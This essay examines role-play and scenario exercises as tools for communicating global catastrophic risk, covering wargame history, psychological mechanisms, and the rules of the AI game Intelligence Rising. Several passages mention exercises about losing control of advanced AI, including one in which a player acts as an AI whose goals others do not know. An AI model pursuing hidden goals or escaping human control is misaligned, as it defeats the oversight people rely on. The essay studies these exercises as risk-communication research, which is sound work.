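# Role-playing and scenario-based exercises as tools for communicating global catastrophic risk

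## What a scenario-based exercise is

A scenario-based exercise is an event in which people respond to an invented situation as it unfolds, guided by a facilitator. Governments, armies, health agencies and research groups use such exercises to prepare for emergencies, and some also use them to make very large risks easier to grasp. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the AI company OpenAI, describes playing the AI system in an exercise about advanced artificial intelligence. The session followed AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress. Each 30-minute round represented a few months of that forecast, during which his character became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems. He saw at once that he had to play a superintelligence and that his plans would probably all be worse than those a real one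 could devise. His opening instructions, however, only required him to roll some dice.

### Risks with almost no precedent

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of control of an advanced AI system. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and scholars mostly treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) list thresholds from 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of losses, up to the death of a quarter of humanity. They call the best-known figures arbitrary. The usual threshold, the death of at least a tenth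 of the world's population, would today mean about 800 million deaths.

By that measure, almost nothing in recorded history qualifies. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million by higher estimates, which is at most 0.25 per cent of humanity. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. Sundaram and Mani's most recent qualifying example is the Black Death, and the one before it is a much-disputed collapse of the human population around the time of the prehistoric eruption of Mount Toba. A speaker therefore cannot help an audience picture such an event by pointing to one that anybody remembers.

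The speaker also can't offer a probability that experts agree on. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, with about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and critics replied that these were subjective guesses. Ord's figure for volcanoes was 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani (Lara Mani also co-wrote the review) put the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6. The volcano figures differ partly because an eruption could threaten civilisation without causing an existential catastrophe, but an audience that hears both numbers may stop listening before the speaker explains this.

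Conventional risk communication informs people about a risk through talks, reports, articles, statistics or films, which they receive passively. Much of it rests on what scholars of science communication call the information deficit assumption, that people neglect a risk because they lack the facts and will take it seriously once an expert supplies them.

Past warnings don't fit that assumption well. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about catastrophic biological risks, then spoke to people who had raised the alarm over nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. Their informants remembered audiences who put off acting because the harm seemed rare, far in the future or somebody else's problem. They also remembered scientists using language their audiences couldn't follow,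 and rival theories that weakened confidence in the basic assessment. Often an event moved people to act. Medical experts struggled to convince American policymakers that a deliberate outbreak would be dangerous until the anthrax letters of 2001. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy had a similar effect for climate change.

This is testimony from experts, many of them advocates looking back, and nobody measured the audiences' beliefs. The same researchers still favor better messages that make the risk tangible, tie it to something familiar such as pandemic influenza, and offer solutions so that people do not become fatalistic. But their cases suggest why someone might try an exercise, which tries to produce a little of the effect the anthrax letters had without a real attack.

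### The parts of an exercise

Designers begin with the aim. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists training, education, exploring possible futures, or some mixture of these. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had by then run their AI game, now known as Intelligence Rising, at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. The aim determines much of the rest of the design. An organiser who wants to find gaps in a hospital's emergency plan needs that hospital's staff and procedures. Strangers and a sheet of rules can be enough if the aim is for newcomers to feel how a technology race works.

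The starting scenario then sets the date, the state of the world and the problem the players face. During the exercise, they don't have to argue about whether the catastrophe could happen, so they have time to consider what to do about it. An organiser can also use the scenario to introduce a contested assumption without drawing attention to it. Avin and colleagues fit dramatic AI progress into an almost foreseeable political future, partly to make the game more engaging, and report that they tell players about this bias at every debrief.

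Then the organiser hands out roles. In a role-play, each participant speaks and decides as an assigned character or organisation, and a briefing explains what that character wants, knows and can do. The briefing is sometimes a sheet of paper; in some early AI games, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand. Roles split up knowledge and interests, so participants cannot simply solve the problem together as a well-meaning committee. The briefing matters most when the role is unfamiliar. Many players in the AI game had some idea of what an American president cares about, but few had any idea of what the head of an AI laboratory cares about.

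Players make decisions in rounds. In the unstructured version of the AI game, a session had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated and then chose actions, some public and some secret. Playing in rounds lets players face the consequences of earlier decisions. For example, a player who hides a research programme in one turn has to deal with a rival's suspicions in the next. The facilitators wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so their rule of thumb was that roughly one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in real life.

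Between rounds, the facilitator tells the players what has happened. Some developments follow from the players' decisions, and others are new problems that the organisers prepared in advance, which exercise designers call "injects". A good inject disrupts a plan the players have grown comfortable with. It also lets the organisers present a particular problem whether or not the players' decisions would have led to it.

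Adjudication is the procedure that then determines what the players' actions bring about, so that their choices have consequences. In the unstructured AI game, the facilitator decided outcomes, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and Avin and colleagues admit that results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. Their later, semi-structured version has eight roles: the president and defence chief of both the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent, two technology companies. Players divide each organisation's limited stock of AI "talent" among research projects and products, then roll one die for every unit committed. Other designs settle outcomes by argument among the players, as in a matrix game, or by a computer model, as in the climate exercise World Climate. With any of these methods, players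 tend to take the ruling as the way the world works, so a bad ruling can teach them something false.

The exercise ends with a debrief, in which people step out of their roles and discuss what happened and why. In the AI game, the facilitator reveals whatever was secret, and the players judge how well their characters met their goals, say what surprised them, and record any rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial for correcting the facilitator's blind spots and consolidating what the players have learned. Without it, each player leaves with only their own version of events, which may be wrong about what the others were doing.

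### A family of formats

Organisers use the names of the formats loosely, so two designers may call the same kind of exercise a tabletop exercise or a wargame. It is easier to distinguish the formats by length, participants' freedom of action and method of adjudication than by name. The entries below are typical cases, and many real exercises fall between two rows.

| Format | Usual length | What players may do | How outcomes get decided |
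|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | Minutes to an hour | Answer one hard choice under time pressure | Usually no ruling; the group compares answers |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours | Discuss and recommend within a prepared scenario | Lightly, by the facilitator or a script |
| Free role-play | A few hours to a day | Anything the character could plausibly attempt | Facilitator's judgement, sometimes with dice |
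| Full wargame | A day to several days | Moves by opposing teams, often within rules | Umpires, rules, dice or models |
| Live exercise | Hours to several days | Carry out real procedures with real staff | Largely by whether the procedures work |
| Solo branching story | Minutes to an hour | Choose from a menu, or type a response | The author's prepared branches, or software |

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs fairly pure tabletop exercises. In the games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, typically 10 to 16 people spend two hours working out what a plausible AI crisis implies and how to respond. In one version, the participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players diagnose the crisis, discuss options that their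 staffs have supposedly drawn up, and agree on a recommendation to the president. Such a session needs little adjudication because the players only have to produce a recommendation. Games in which teams compete over many turns take longer. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race that takes four to five hours, usually with four teams.

In April 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) held Exercise Polaris II, a two-day live exercise in which an invented bacterium spread around the world. According to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026), a reprint of the WHO press release, 26 countries and territories, 600 health emergency experts and more than 25 partner organisations took part. NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic* (2026) reports that countries activated their real emergency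 structures, which a discussion round a table never requires. Activating them can show whether the right official answers the phone. Live exercises involve little pretending, though, because people mostly do their own jobs.

Solo formats are at the other extreme. They are cheap, and one person can play at home. *Rehearsing the future*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presents a free single-player prototype in which an AI model scores the player. Its developers ask whether one player can capture the dynamics between people that make these exercises powerful, and whether it is responsible to leave the scoring to AI. The first doubt seems to me the more serious for any format without other people. A menu of choices can present a dilemma, but the player doesn't have to deal with people who might get angry or break a promise.

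### When role-play suits a problem

Role-play costs more than a lecture, so it helps to know where it has a chance of earning the expense. Avin and colleagues take their criteria from two earlier writers. Edward Parson, in 1996, recommended role-play for problems whose stakes justify a large investment in understanding decisions and whose complexity limits the usual decision-making procedures. He set three conditions:

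- Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties.
- The options open to those parties are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added two more in 2001: large changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. When only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from the past and doesn't need a game. Conflict matters because opponents provoke each other into moves that a lone analyst would not think of.

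A severe pandemic meets all five conditions reasonably well. A government that detects the first cases must decide how soon to report them, and it has reason to delay if it expects its neighbours to respond with travel and trade bans. The neighbours, expecting a delay, have reason to impose the bans early. Some options, such as closing schools, are in existing plans, but others would have to be invented under pressure. Health ministries, hospitals, airlines, vaccine makers and the WHO would all have to act together. The changes would be enormous. Although the countries are not enemies, they would compete for scarce vaccine and argue over who was to blame.

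However, the fit is only partial. How fast the pathogen spreads and whom it kills are biological facts that players cannot discover by bargaining, so the organiser has to supply them from a model or a guess. An asteroid on course for Earth is a purer case, since it has no interests and cannot bargain. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (Ravan, De Groeve and colleagues, 2022) reports on an asteroid impact exercise at the Planetary Defense Conference of April 2021. In that scenario, the decisions about whom to warn and how to prepare are the part worth acting out.

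Armstrong's subject was forecasting, and Parson's was learning about decisions. Neither subject covers whether role-play makes an audience take a risk seriously. Players could role-play a problem that satisfies all five conditions and be no more worried afterwards.

### From Prussian wargames to AI

Avin and colleagues trace serious role-play to Prussian wargames of the late eighteenth century. In the version that the Prussian army adopted in the 1820s, officers gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces and settled combat with dice and tables. Later in the century, some officers dropped most of the tables and let an experienced umpire decide. Designers still argue over these two approaches, known as rigid and free adjudication. Spenser Wilkinson championed wargames in the British army in the 1880s. In the 1950s, when nuclear weapons existed, researchers at RAND shifted the focus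 from troop movements to leaders' decisions. They developed political games in which players took the parts of governments in an international crisis and referees ruled on their moves.

Civilian versions followed, including Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which former American officials played out a smallpox attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, takes part in tabletop exercises to raise awareness among decision-makers and to work out concrete actions, according to its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. One that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference featured a fictional monkeypox outbreak, and its report circulated on social media when real monkeypox cases turned up in several countries. Climate educators built mock negotiations, and AI researchers began running games in the late 2010s. By the time Lara Mani convened a workshop on scenarios for unlikely,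 high-impact risks, the *Scenarios Workshop (Closed Event)* of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) could invite practitioners from disaster reduction, planetary defence, biosecurity, AI and nuclear risk. The pace has since picked up. RAND played 26 AI games on economic and social disruption between April 2025 and May 2026. The loss-of-control volume of RAND's *Infinite Potential* also draws on 26 games, though the two sets share a scenario and may overlap. In October 2026 Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, described executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms privately gaming out the public revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. OpenAI said that its teams work through such scenarios without treating them as inevitable. The WHO plans to launch a worldwide exercise programme in December 2026 because, according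 to WHO's *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026), having plans does not always mean being ready to act.

### Four views of what exercises are for

People who run, study or distrust these exercises disagree about what they are good for. Advocates of role-play as communication hold that embodiment, which means acting from inside a role and bearing the consequences of its decisions, lets people grasp a catastrophe in a way that reading or hearing about it does not. Scenario planners who work without roles think that contrasting stories about the future, often built from a two-by-two grid called a scenario matrix, can broaden people's thinking without anyone having to play a role. Many emergency planners and wargamers care less about persuasion than about giving people practice and finding gaps in plans and knowledge. Sceptics suspect that players mostly come away with the designer's assumptions,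 which are harder to question after living through them.

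## The case for putting people in a role

The case for role-play as communication starts from the fact that players have to make decisions during an imagined catastrophe, whereas people listening to a talk can agree with all of it without deciding anything. In a pandemic exercise, for example, someone playing a health minister who must decide by four o'clock whether to close the airports over eleven cases has to work out what the warning means in practice.

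Shahar Avin of CSER conceived the AI game Intelligence Rising after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. There he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviews the ways people learn about that future, such as novels, films, expert surveys and trend lines, and observes that most leave the audience passive. A video game gives the player something to do, but only within a world the developers have already built. In a role-play, experts and newcomers can work out the future together. Avin doesn't claim that role-play is the best tool for everything, since gaps in the players' knowledge, for example, can slow or derail the conversation.

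CSER's aims for the game are to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, to study how players think, and to make very powerful AI and its risks "feel more plausible". The last aim needs a separate justification, because a risk can feel more plausible to someone who has learned nothing new about it.

Lara Mani came to the subject after a doctorate on using video games to teach people about volcanic hazards. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees, Dr. Paul Ingram* (2023), she says that many people see climate change as a distant problem that does not affect them, so they feel little concern and do little. She would start by building awareness among people who govern. Her CSER staff profile, *Lara Mani*, lists role-playing games among her methods, but describes her research as a search for evidence about which methods, tools and messages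 work.

### Perla and McGrady's argument

Perla and McGrady (2011) make a fuller argument, drawn from military gaming, in *Why Wargaming Works*. Both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. They try to explain why games sometimes change the people who play them, and begin by conceding that the record is uneven. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency's 2004 game did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

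Perla and McGrady begin their explanation with stories. A reader believes a frightening scene for a moment and only then discounts it as fiction. They cite an experiment in which students read one of two accounts of how George Washington became the first American president. One gave the facts, and the other built suspense about whether he would win. Students who read the suspenseful version took longer to answer whether Washington was the first president, although they knew that he was. They admit that this doesn't prove much, but it fits their own sense that reality takes a moment to return after a good novel or film.

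Perla and McGrady argue that a game goes further than a book or film because the players write part of the story. The designers supply the scenario and events, or "presented narrative". The players add a "constructed narrative" through what they decide and how they explain it to one another. They therefore suspend disbelief twice, once when they enter the role and again when they use it to move the story along. They are also responsible for what follows and, unlike a novel's readers, may have to explain to a furious colleague why the city ran out of vaccine. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living", and they expect players to remember it more deeply than a book or film and to carry some of the emotion back into real life.

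Perla and McGrady give conflicting accounts of how having to act affects belief. They first say that readers briefly believe a story because they don't need to act on it. The slower mental process that sorts fact from fiction works harder when a person has to use the information. By that account, players, who must act, should doubt the story more than readers do. Perla and McGrady later conclude the opposite, that having to act keeps disbelief away. The two accounts could be reconciled if players act only inside the fiction and check only whether a move makes sense there. But that is a guess, and Perla and McGrady report no experiment that compares players with readers.

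Perla and McGrady's best example of influence also concerns a reader. Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about biological terrorism, alarmed President Clinton so much that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility. The White House ran a wargame on the subject at about the same time, in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April and then asked Congress for a further $294 million for counterterrorism. The game may have helped, but Perla and McGrady don't say that Clinton played in it.

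They do warn that games can also persuade people of false things, and they fault the smallpox exercise Dark Winter for assuming that each patient would infect ten others.

### Three senses of embodiment

Advocates often use "embodiment" to mean three things that tend to occur together in a good exercise. An argument for one does not automatically support the others.

Perla and McGrady give a good deal of weight to bodily immersion, which comes from the layout of the rooms, walking across to talk to somebody, and handling a map or a telephone. Virtual reality can supply a version of it without any other people. The developers of Intelligence Rising also built an online version, but told Axios that the results from the board game are more instructive. This might be because bodily immersion matters, or equally because people round a table can see each other's faces, interrupt, and plot during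 the coffee break.

Role-playing can also mean speaking as someone else. A player says "I can't sell this to my party" and means the character's party. The briefing slides for the AI game, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, ask players to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". Playing a character may show a cautious official what it is like to bluff. Perla and McGrady write that people who know a role is artificial can enter into it in ways that differ from how they normally present themselves.

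Embodiment can also mean owning a decision and its consequences. The player makes a choice, cannot take it back, and has to live with the result for the rest of the session. Avin and colleagues had this in mind when they set out to have players face hard strategic decisions "from a position of power". UNGA Guide's *The Science of Engaging Existential Risk*, a panel abstract, lists a lack of perceived agency among the reasons people avoid thinking about existential threats. Role-play may help with this, since even a pretend decision gives the player some power during the session.

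Role-play can combine responsibility for decisions, speaking as someone else and a sense of physical presence, but each can occur without the others. A health official who plays herself in a live exercise is responsible for her decisions but doesn't speak as anyone else. A stage actor speaks as someone else, but the playwright has already made the decisions. A person watching a flood through a virtual-reality headset feels physically present but decides nothing, while a player in a text chat can act as president without feeling physically present in the scene. If most of the benefit comes from responsibility for decisions, an organiser can drop the characters and let people play themselves. If it comes from physical presence, moving the game online to reach more people would lose that benefit.

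### Why acting in a role might work

The psychological theories that could support role-play mostly come from research on other subjects, including charity, persuasion and reading. Each gives a different reason why an exercise might succeed and why it might fail.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people judge how much something matters by how they feel about it, and that their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people affected. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), he called this psychic numbing. In a donation experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave more than twice as much after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations.

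An exercise might get round this numbing by giving the player one frightened colleague or one overwhelmed hospital to deal with. The player would feel something and take that feeling as a sign that the risk is serious. If so, exercises with a few identifiable victims should move people more than exercises with a billion dead, and players who feel little should not change much. But a player cast as president may see only casualty totals, which would bring the numbing back. Perla and McGrady suggested giving Dark Winter fewer but more affecting victims, such as pregnant women, which fits Slovic's theory well. However, PreventionWeb's *Creativity*, a piece on communicating disaster risk, warns that strong emotions can limit people's ability to engage with climate change.

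*Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, provides a theory that explains Mani's obstacle. An event can be distant in time or space, socially distant because it happens to people unlike oneself, or hypothetical because it may never happen. The more distant an event is, the more abstractly people think about it, so they may think about love when a wedding is a year away and about parking the day before. An exercise can reduce all four distances by setting a date, naming a place, giving the player a role, and treating the event as having already happened.

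Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, identify a related barrier: stories about human extinction from AI lack "self-referential anchors", points at which listeners can connect the danger with themselves. If role-play helps by making the risk feel near, players should describe the risk in more practical detail afterwards, and an exercise set in their own city next spring should work better than one set abroad in 2060. The role itself can reduce this nearness, since most people are socially distant from the president of China. Under the theory, nearness also does not necessarily increase concern. People judge distant plans largely by how desirable they are and near ones by how feasible they are, so a player may be struck mainly by how hard prevention would be.

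People often find their own arguments more convincing than anyone else's, an effect called self-persuasion. In *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a talk defending a view while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the view than the listeners did. Someone who has to argue a case looks for good reasons, puts them into familiar words, and cannot easily dismiss them as another person's propaganda.

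Self-persuasion should therefore leave a player cast as the worried scientist more worried, but it should also leave a player who spends four hours arguing for speed as the head of an AI company less worried. An organiser who relies on self-persuasion has to watch who argues for what, because a game about a race has many roles that argue for speed.

**Perspective-taking.** In *Perspective Taking* (1997), Daniel Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani found that people told to imagine how another person felt experienced empathy, while those told to imagine how they would feel in that person's place experienced both empathy and personal distress. Role-players do something close to the latter, and also learn what the official they play knows, fears and cannot do. Perla and McGrady expect players to gain empathy for the decision-makers whose roles they take.

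Playing a role should make players better at explaining why people in that role act as they do. It isn't obvious that it should make them fear the catastrophe more, and they might just become more forgiving of governments that delay. Imagining a role without playing it also seems to be a poor way to predict what people will decide. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in which experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts badly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position, and much better when they took roles and interacted. They also cite Linda Babcock and colleagues, who found that people read the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. Players who gain insight into one side may therefore lose some insight into the others. Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that their own game is limited to the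 viewpoints of the powerful.

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a narrative affects readers, using a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fiction made little difference. The explanation is that events and images take up readers' attention, leaving little for objections.

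Perla and McGrady expect a game to absorb people even more than a story does, but it may not, because players stop to read rules, wait for other teams and roll dice, as Steven Adler did when he played the AI. If absorption causes the effect, the effect should be larger for players who were more absorbed. A film that absorbs people to the same degree should also work just as well, for far less money per person.

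The remaining mechanism is being thwarted, an idea that comes more from game designers than from any founding paper in psychology. One player makes a sensible plan, and another wrecks it for equally sensible reasons. The first player learns that the outcome depends on other people's choices and that one side's good intentions are not enough. In the AI game, Avin and colleagues found that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to reach a good outcome. Yet in almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved risky.

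*Role-playing urgency* (Anthrodendum, 2018) describes the same pull in World Climate, a mock climate negotiation whose players shared a global temperature goal. At the debrief, a player called Abe was disappointed because he had been playing to win for the United States. The player who had represented the European Union wanted another round to "get that number down".

This mechanism suits AI and climate change, where the parties can block each other, but is less useful for asteroid risk. It should change players' beliefs about coordination more than their beliefs about the chance of disaster. However, players who happen to meet agreeable rivals may draw the opposite lesson, that cooperation is easy.

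### Experience and rare events

Research on risky choices gives little support to the simpler claim that experience teaches people about risk better than description does.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguished two ways of facing a gamble. In a decision from description, a person has a summary of the possible outcomes and their odds, as in a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet. In a decision from experience, the person has only the past to go on, as when deciding whether to back up a hard drive. In a later chapter, they compare decisions from experience to those of nineteenth-century whalers. Each day in a stretch of water was a draw from an unknown distribution, and after enough draws the captain decided whether to stay or move on.

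*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) summarises the research as finding that people give rare events too much weight when they choose from a description, but behave as if they give them too little when they choose from experience. For example, when people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first. After fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they come to favour the gamble, which usually loses nothing.

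Sampling error may be part of the reason, since a small sample will often miss a rare event altogether. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attribute the gap to this, but Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains.

Arithmetic alone can explain much of why people underestimate rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year, the probability that a person lives through *n* years without seeing it is 0.99ⁿ, or 82 per cent over 20 years and 67 per cent over 40. So among a hundred people with 20 independent years of experience each, about 82 have never seen the disaster and may treat the risk as zero. The other 18 have seen it at least once, so in their experience it happens in at least 5 per cent of years, which is at least five times the true rate. The average rate across all hundred people's experience is right, but most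 of them underestimate the risk.

An exercise works differently, because the disaster happens every time. A player who treated the session as a fair sample would put the risk at 100 per cent instead of 1. A careful player knows that the organiser chose the event in advance. In Bayesian terms, how much the session should change a player's estimate depends on the probability that the organiser would stage a disaster if the real risk is high, divided by the probability that they would stage one if it is low. The organiser would have staged it either way, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and a player who arrived believing the risk was 1 in 100 should leave believing the same. To teach the true frequency through experience, the organiser would need to run sessions for a hundred groups, about ninety-nine of which would see no disaster.

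A player can still have good reason to care more afterwards. The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a player believes that an outbreak with a 1 per cent annual chance would cost 100 billion dollars, an expected loss of 1 billion a year. During the exercise, the player sees hospitals, ports and payrolls fail together, and revises the cost to 300 billion. The expected loss is now 3 billion a year, so spending more on prevention makes sense even though the probability hasn't changed. This assumes that the organiser portrayed the failures accurately. Perla and McGrady similarly want games to explore events by their consequences rather than their relative probabilities, because "consequences affect emotions, relationships, and values". The player can also reasonably revise the probability if the briefing contains evidence that is new to them,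 but they could do that by reading the briefing without playing.

The research on rare events therefore supports a narrower case for exercises. Most people have never experienced a global catastrophe and so are probably too little concerned about one, and an exercise raises their concern. An organiser can't tell from the laboratory results whether it will rise to about the right level or well above it. The results also raise a difficulty for advocates of exercises, because if people overweight rare events that they read about, a talk that simply states the odds should be enough. That may not be true of global catastrophes, since the laboratory gambles had small stakes and exact odds, and experts cannot agree on the odds of a global catastrophe.

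### What would count against each mechanism

Most of these mechanisms could operate in the same session. A rise in concern after an exercise would be consistent with nearly all of them, but more specific observations could rule some out.

| Proposed mechanism | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Feeling makes large harms register | Casualty totals move players as much as individual victims do, or concern rises in players who felt nothing |
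| The exercise shortens psychological distance | A scenario set far away and decades ahead works as well as one set close to home next year |
| Players persuade themselves | Players who argued against taking the risk seriously become as worried as those who argued for it |
| Players take another's perspective | Players explain an official's decisions no better than people who only read the official's briefing |
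| The story absorbs players | The least absorbed players change their beliefs as much as the most absorbed |
| Players discover interdependence by being thwarted | Solo players, or players whom nobody obstructed, learn as much about the difficulty of coordination |

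## How exercises about advanced AI are played

Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise each take players through several years of rapid AI progress in less than a day. In Intelligence Rising, governments and companies race to build powerful AI, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe. The AI Futures exercise has one player act as the AI, whose goals the other players may not know.

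### From free play to fixed rules

Avin, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page ran the first trial of Intelligence Rising in July 2017, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for, such as breaking up a technology company, poaching its researchers or spying on it.

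Avin and colleagues reproduce the closing bulletin from one of these sessions, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment stood at 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a universal basic income. Several sources had told the *New York Times* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking, now existed. Their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars.

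A free-form game can develop in any direction, which makes sessions hard to compare, and it needs an expert facilitator. In late summer 2019, a group of designers spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute turning the free-form game into a tabletop game with fixed teams and resources. They revised it in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April, after the pandemic had stopped in-person meetings. In-person games resumed in 2022, the year the designers' charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, was founded. Two of the five versions CSER lists are still free-form, one for large groups and the other for AI researchers in training and senior decision-makers.

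### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Players form four teams representing the United States, China, an American company (usually Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese company (usually Tencent or Baidu). The designers tried other teams when the game was still free-form, but players who could neither build advanced AI nor govern the firms that did had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome.

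Each turn represents two years, and a standard game covers 10 to 14 years. The teams negotiate first, then each team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once.

A team may take up to two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words, and it divides its research capacity among projects. The limit on actions forces teams to choose among issues. An American team that uses one action on the next election and the other on China has none left for safety, however much its players care about it. Teams can keep both their policy actions and their research allocations secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them in private.

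Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The number of options overwhelmed players of the first structured version, and some chose at random. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, this can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a very broad collection of AI services. Products developed along the way carry "concerns", harms that persist unless someone spends effort reducing them.

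The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and uses these numbers to judge whether an action succeeds. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10. An American election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator rolls a die to decide the result, taking into account the state of the economy, unrest and any foreign interference.

Each team has its own conditions for victory, and a state can win by accumulating any of the three kinds of power. A team that deploys radically transformative AI must roll dice to determine whether it is safe, and the odds are better if players have already done the safety research. If the roll fails, every team loses, including the one that came first.

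### One turn, with invented numbers

Suppose it is the third turn, global stability has fallen to 5, and an American election is due next turn. The numbers and the thresholds for success in this example are invented, but the moves resemble ones that players have made.

| Team | First policy action | Second policy action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Starts a jobs programme before the election | 1 unit on safety |
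| China | Invests in chip factories | Hacks Alphabet (secret) | 2 units on safety |
| Alphabet | Founds a safety institute with the US government | Opens a laboratory in Europe | 5 units on the next advance in the tree (secret) |
| Tencent | Pays for university scholarships | Recruits staff through its video games | 2 units on software that automates office work |

During the negotiation, Alphabet's players promise the American team that they will put two of their five units into safety, but they then put all five into the project. They roll one die for each unit in the project, which succeeds if at least two dice show a five or a six. Breaking the promise raises their chance of success from 26 per cent to 54 per cent. The players roll two sixes, and the facilitator tells only them that they have made the breakthrough.

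China then tries to hack Alphabet. China has a cyber power of 5 and Alphabet has 3. Each side adds a die roll to its cyber power, and the attacker needs the higher total, which gives China a 72 per cent chance of success. China rolls a four and Alphabet a two, so China wins by 9 to 5. The facilitator takes the Chinese players aside and tells them what Alphabet has been doing and that they now have a copy. They walk over to Tencent's table and share it.

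Tencent's office software also succeeds and puts many people out of work. No team has an action left to respond, and stability falls to 4. The facilitator then reads out the public news of visas, scholarships, a new safety institute and redundancies. The American players start the next turn rather pleased with the institute. They are the only players who don't know that the breakthrough has happened, and Alphabet's players don't know that they have lost their lead.

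A lecturer could explain in a minute that companies might break safety promises and that rivals might steal their work, but the American players learn this during the game, when they next try to use the institute to slow Alphabet down.

### Patterns in 43 games

In a 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The study draws on the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had also helped design the game. They were supposed to fill in a form after every session but did so for only 17 of the 43. For the rest, they relied on memory and, in some cases, a report written for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three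 questions: what policymakers should know, what kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Finally, they grouped all the answers using virtual sticky notes. Working separately kept the facilitators from copying one another when they listed their answers, but they had already been sharing lessons for years.

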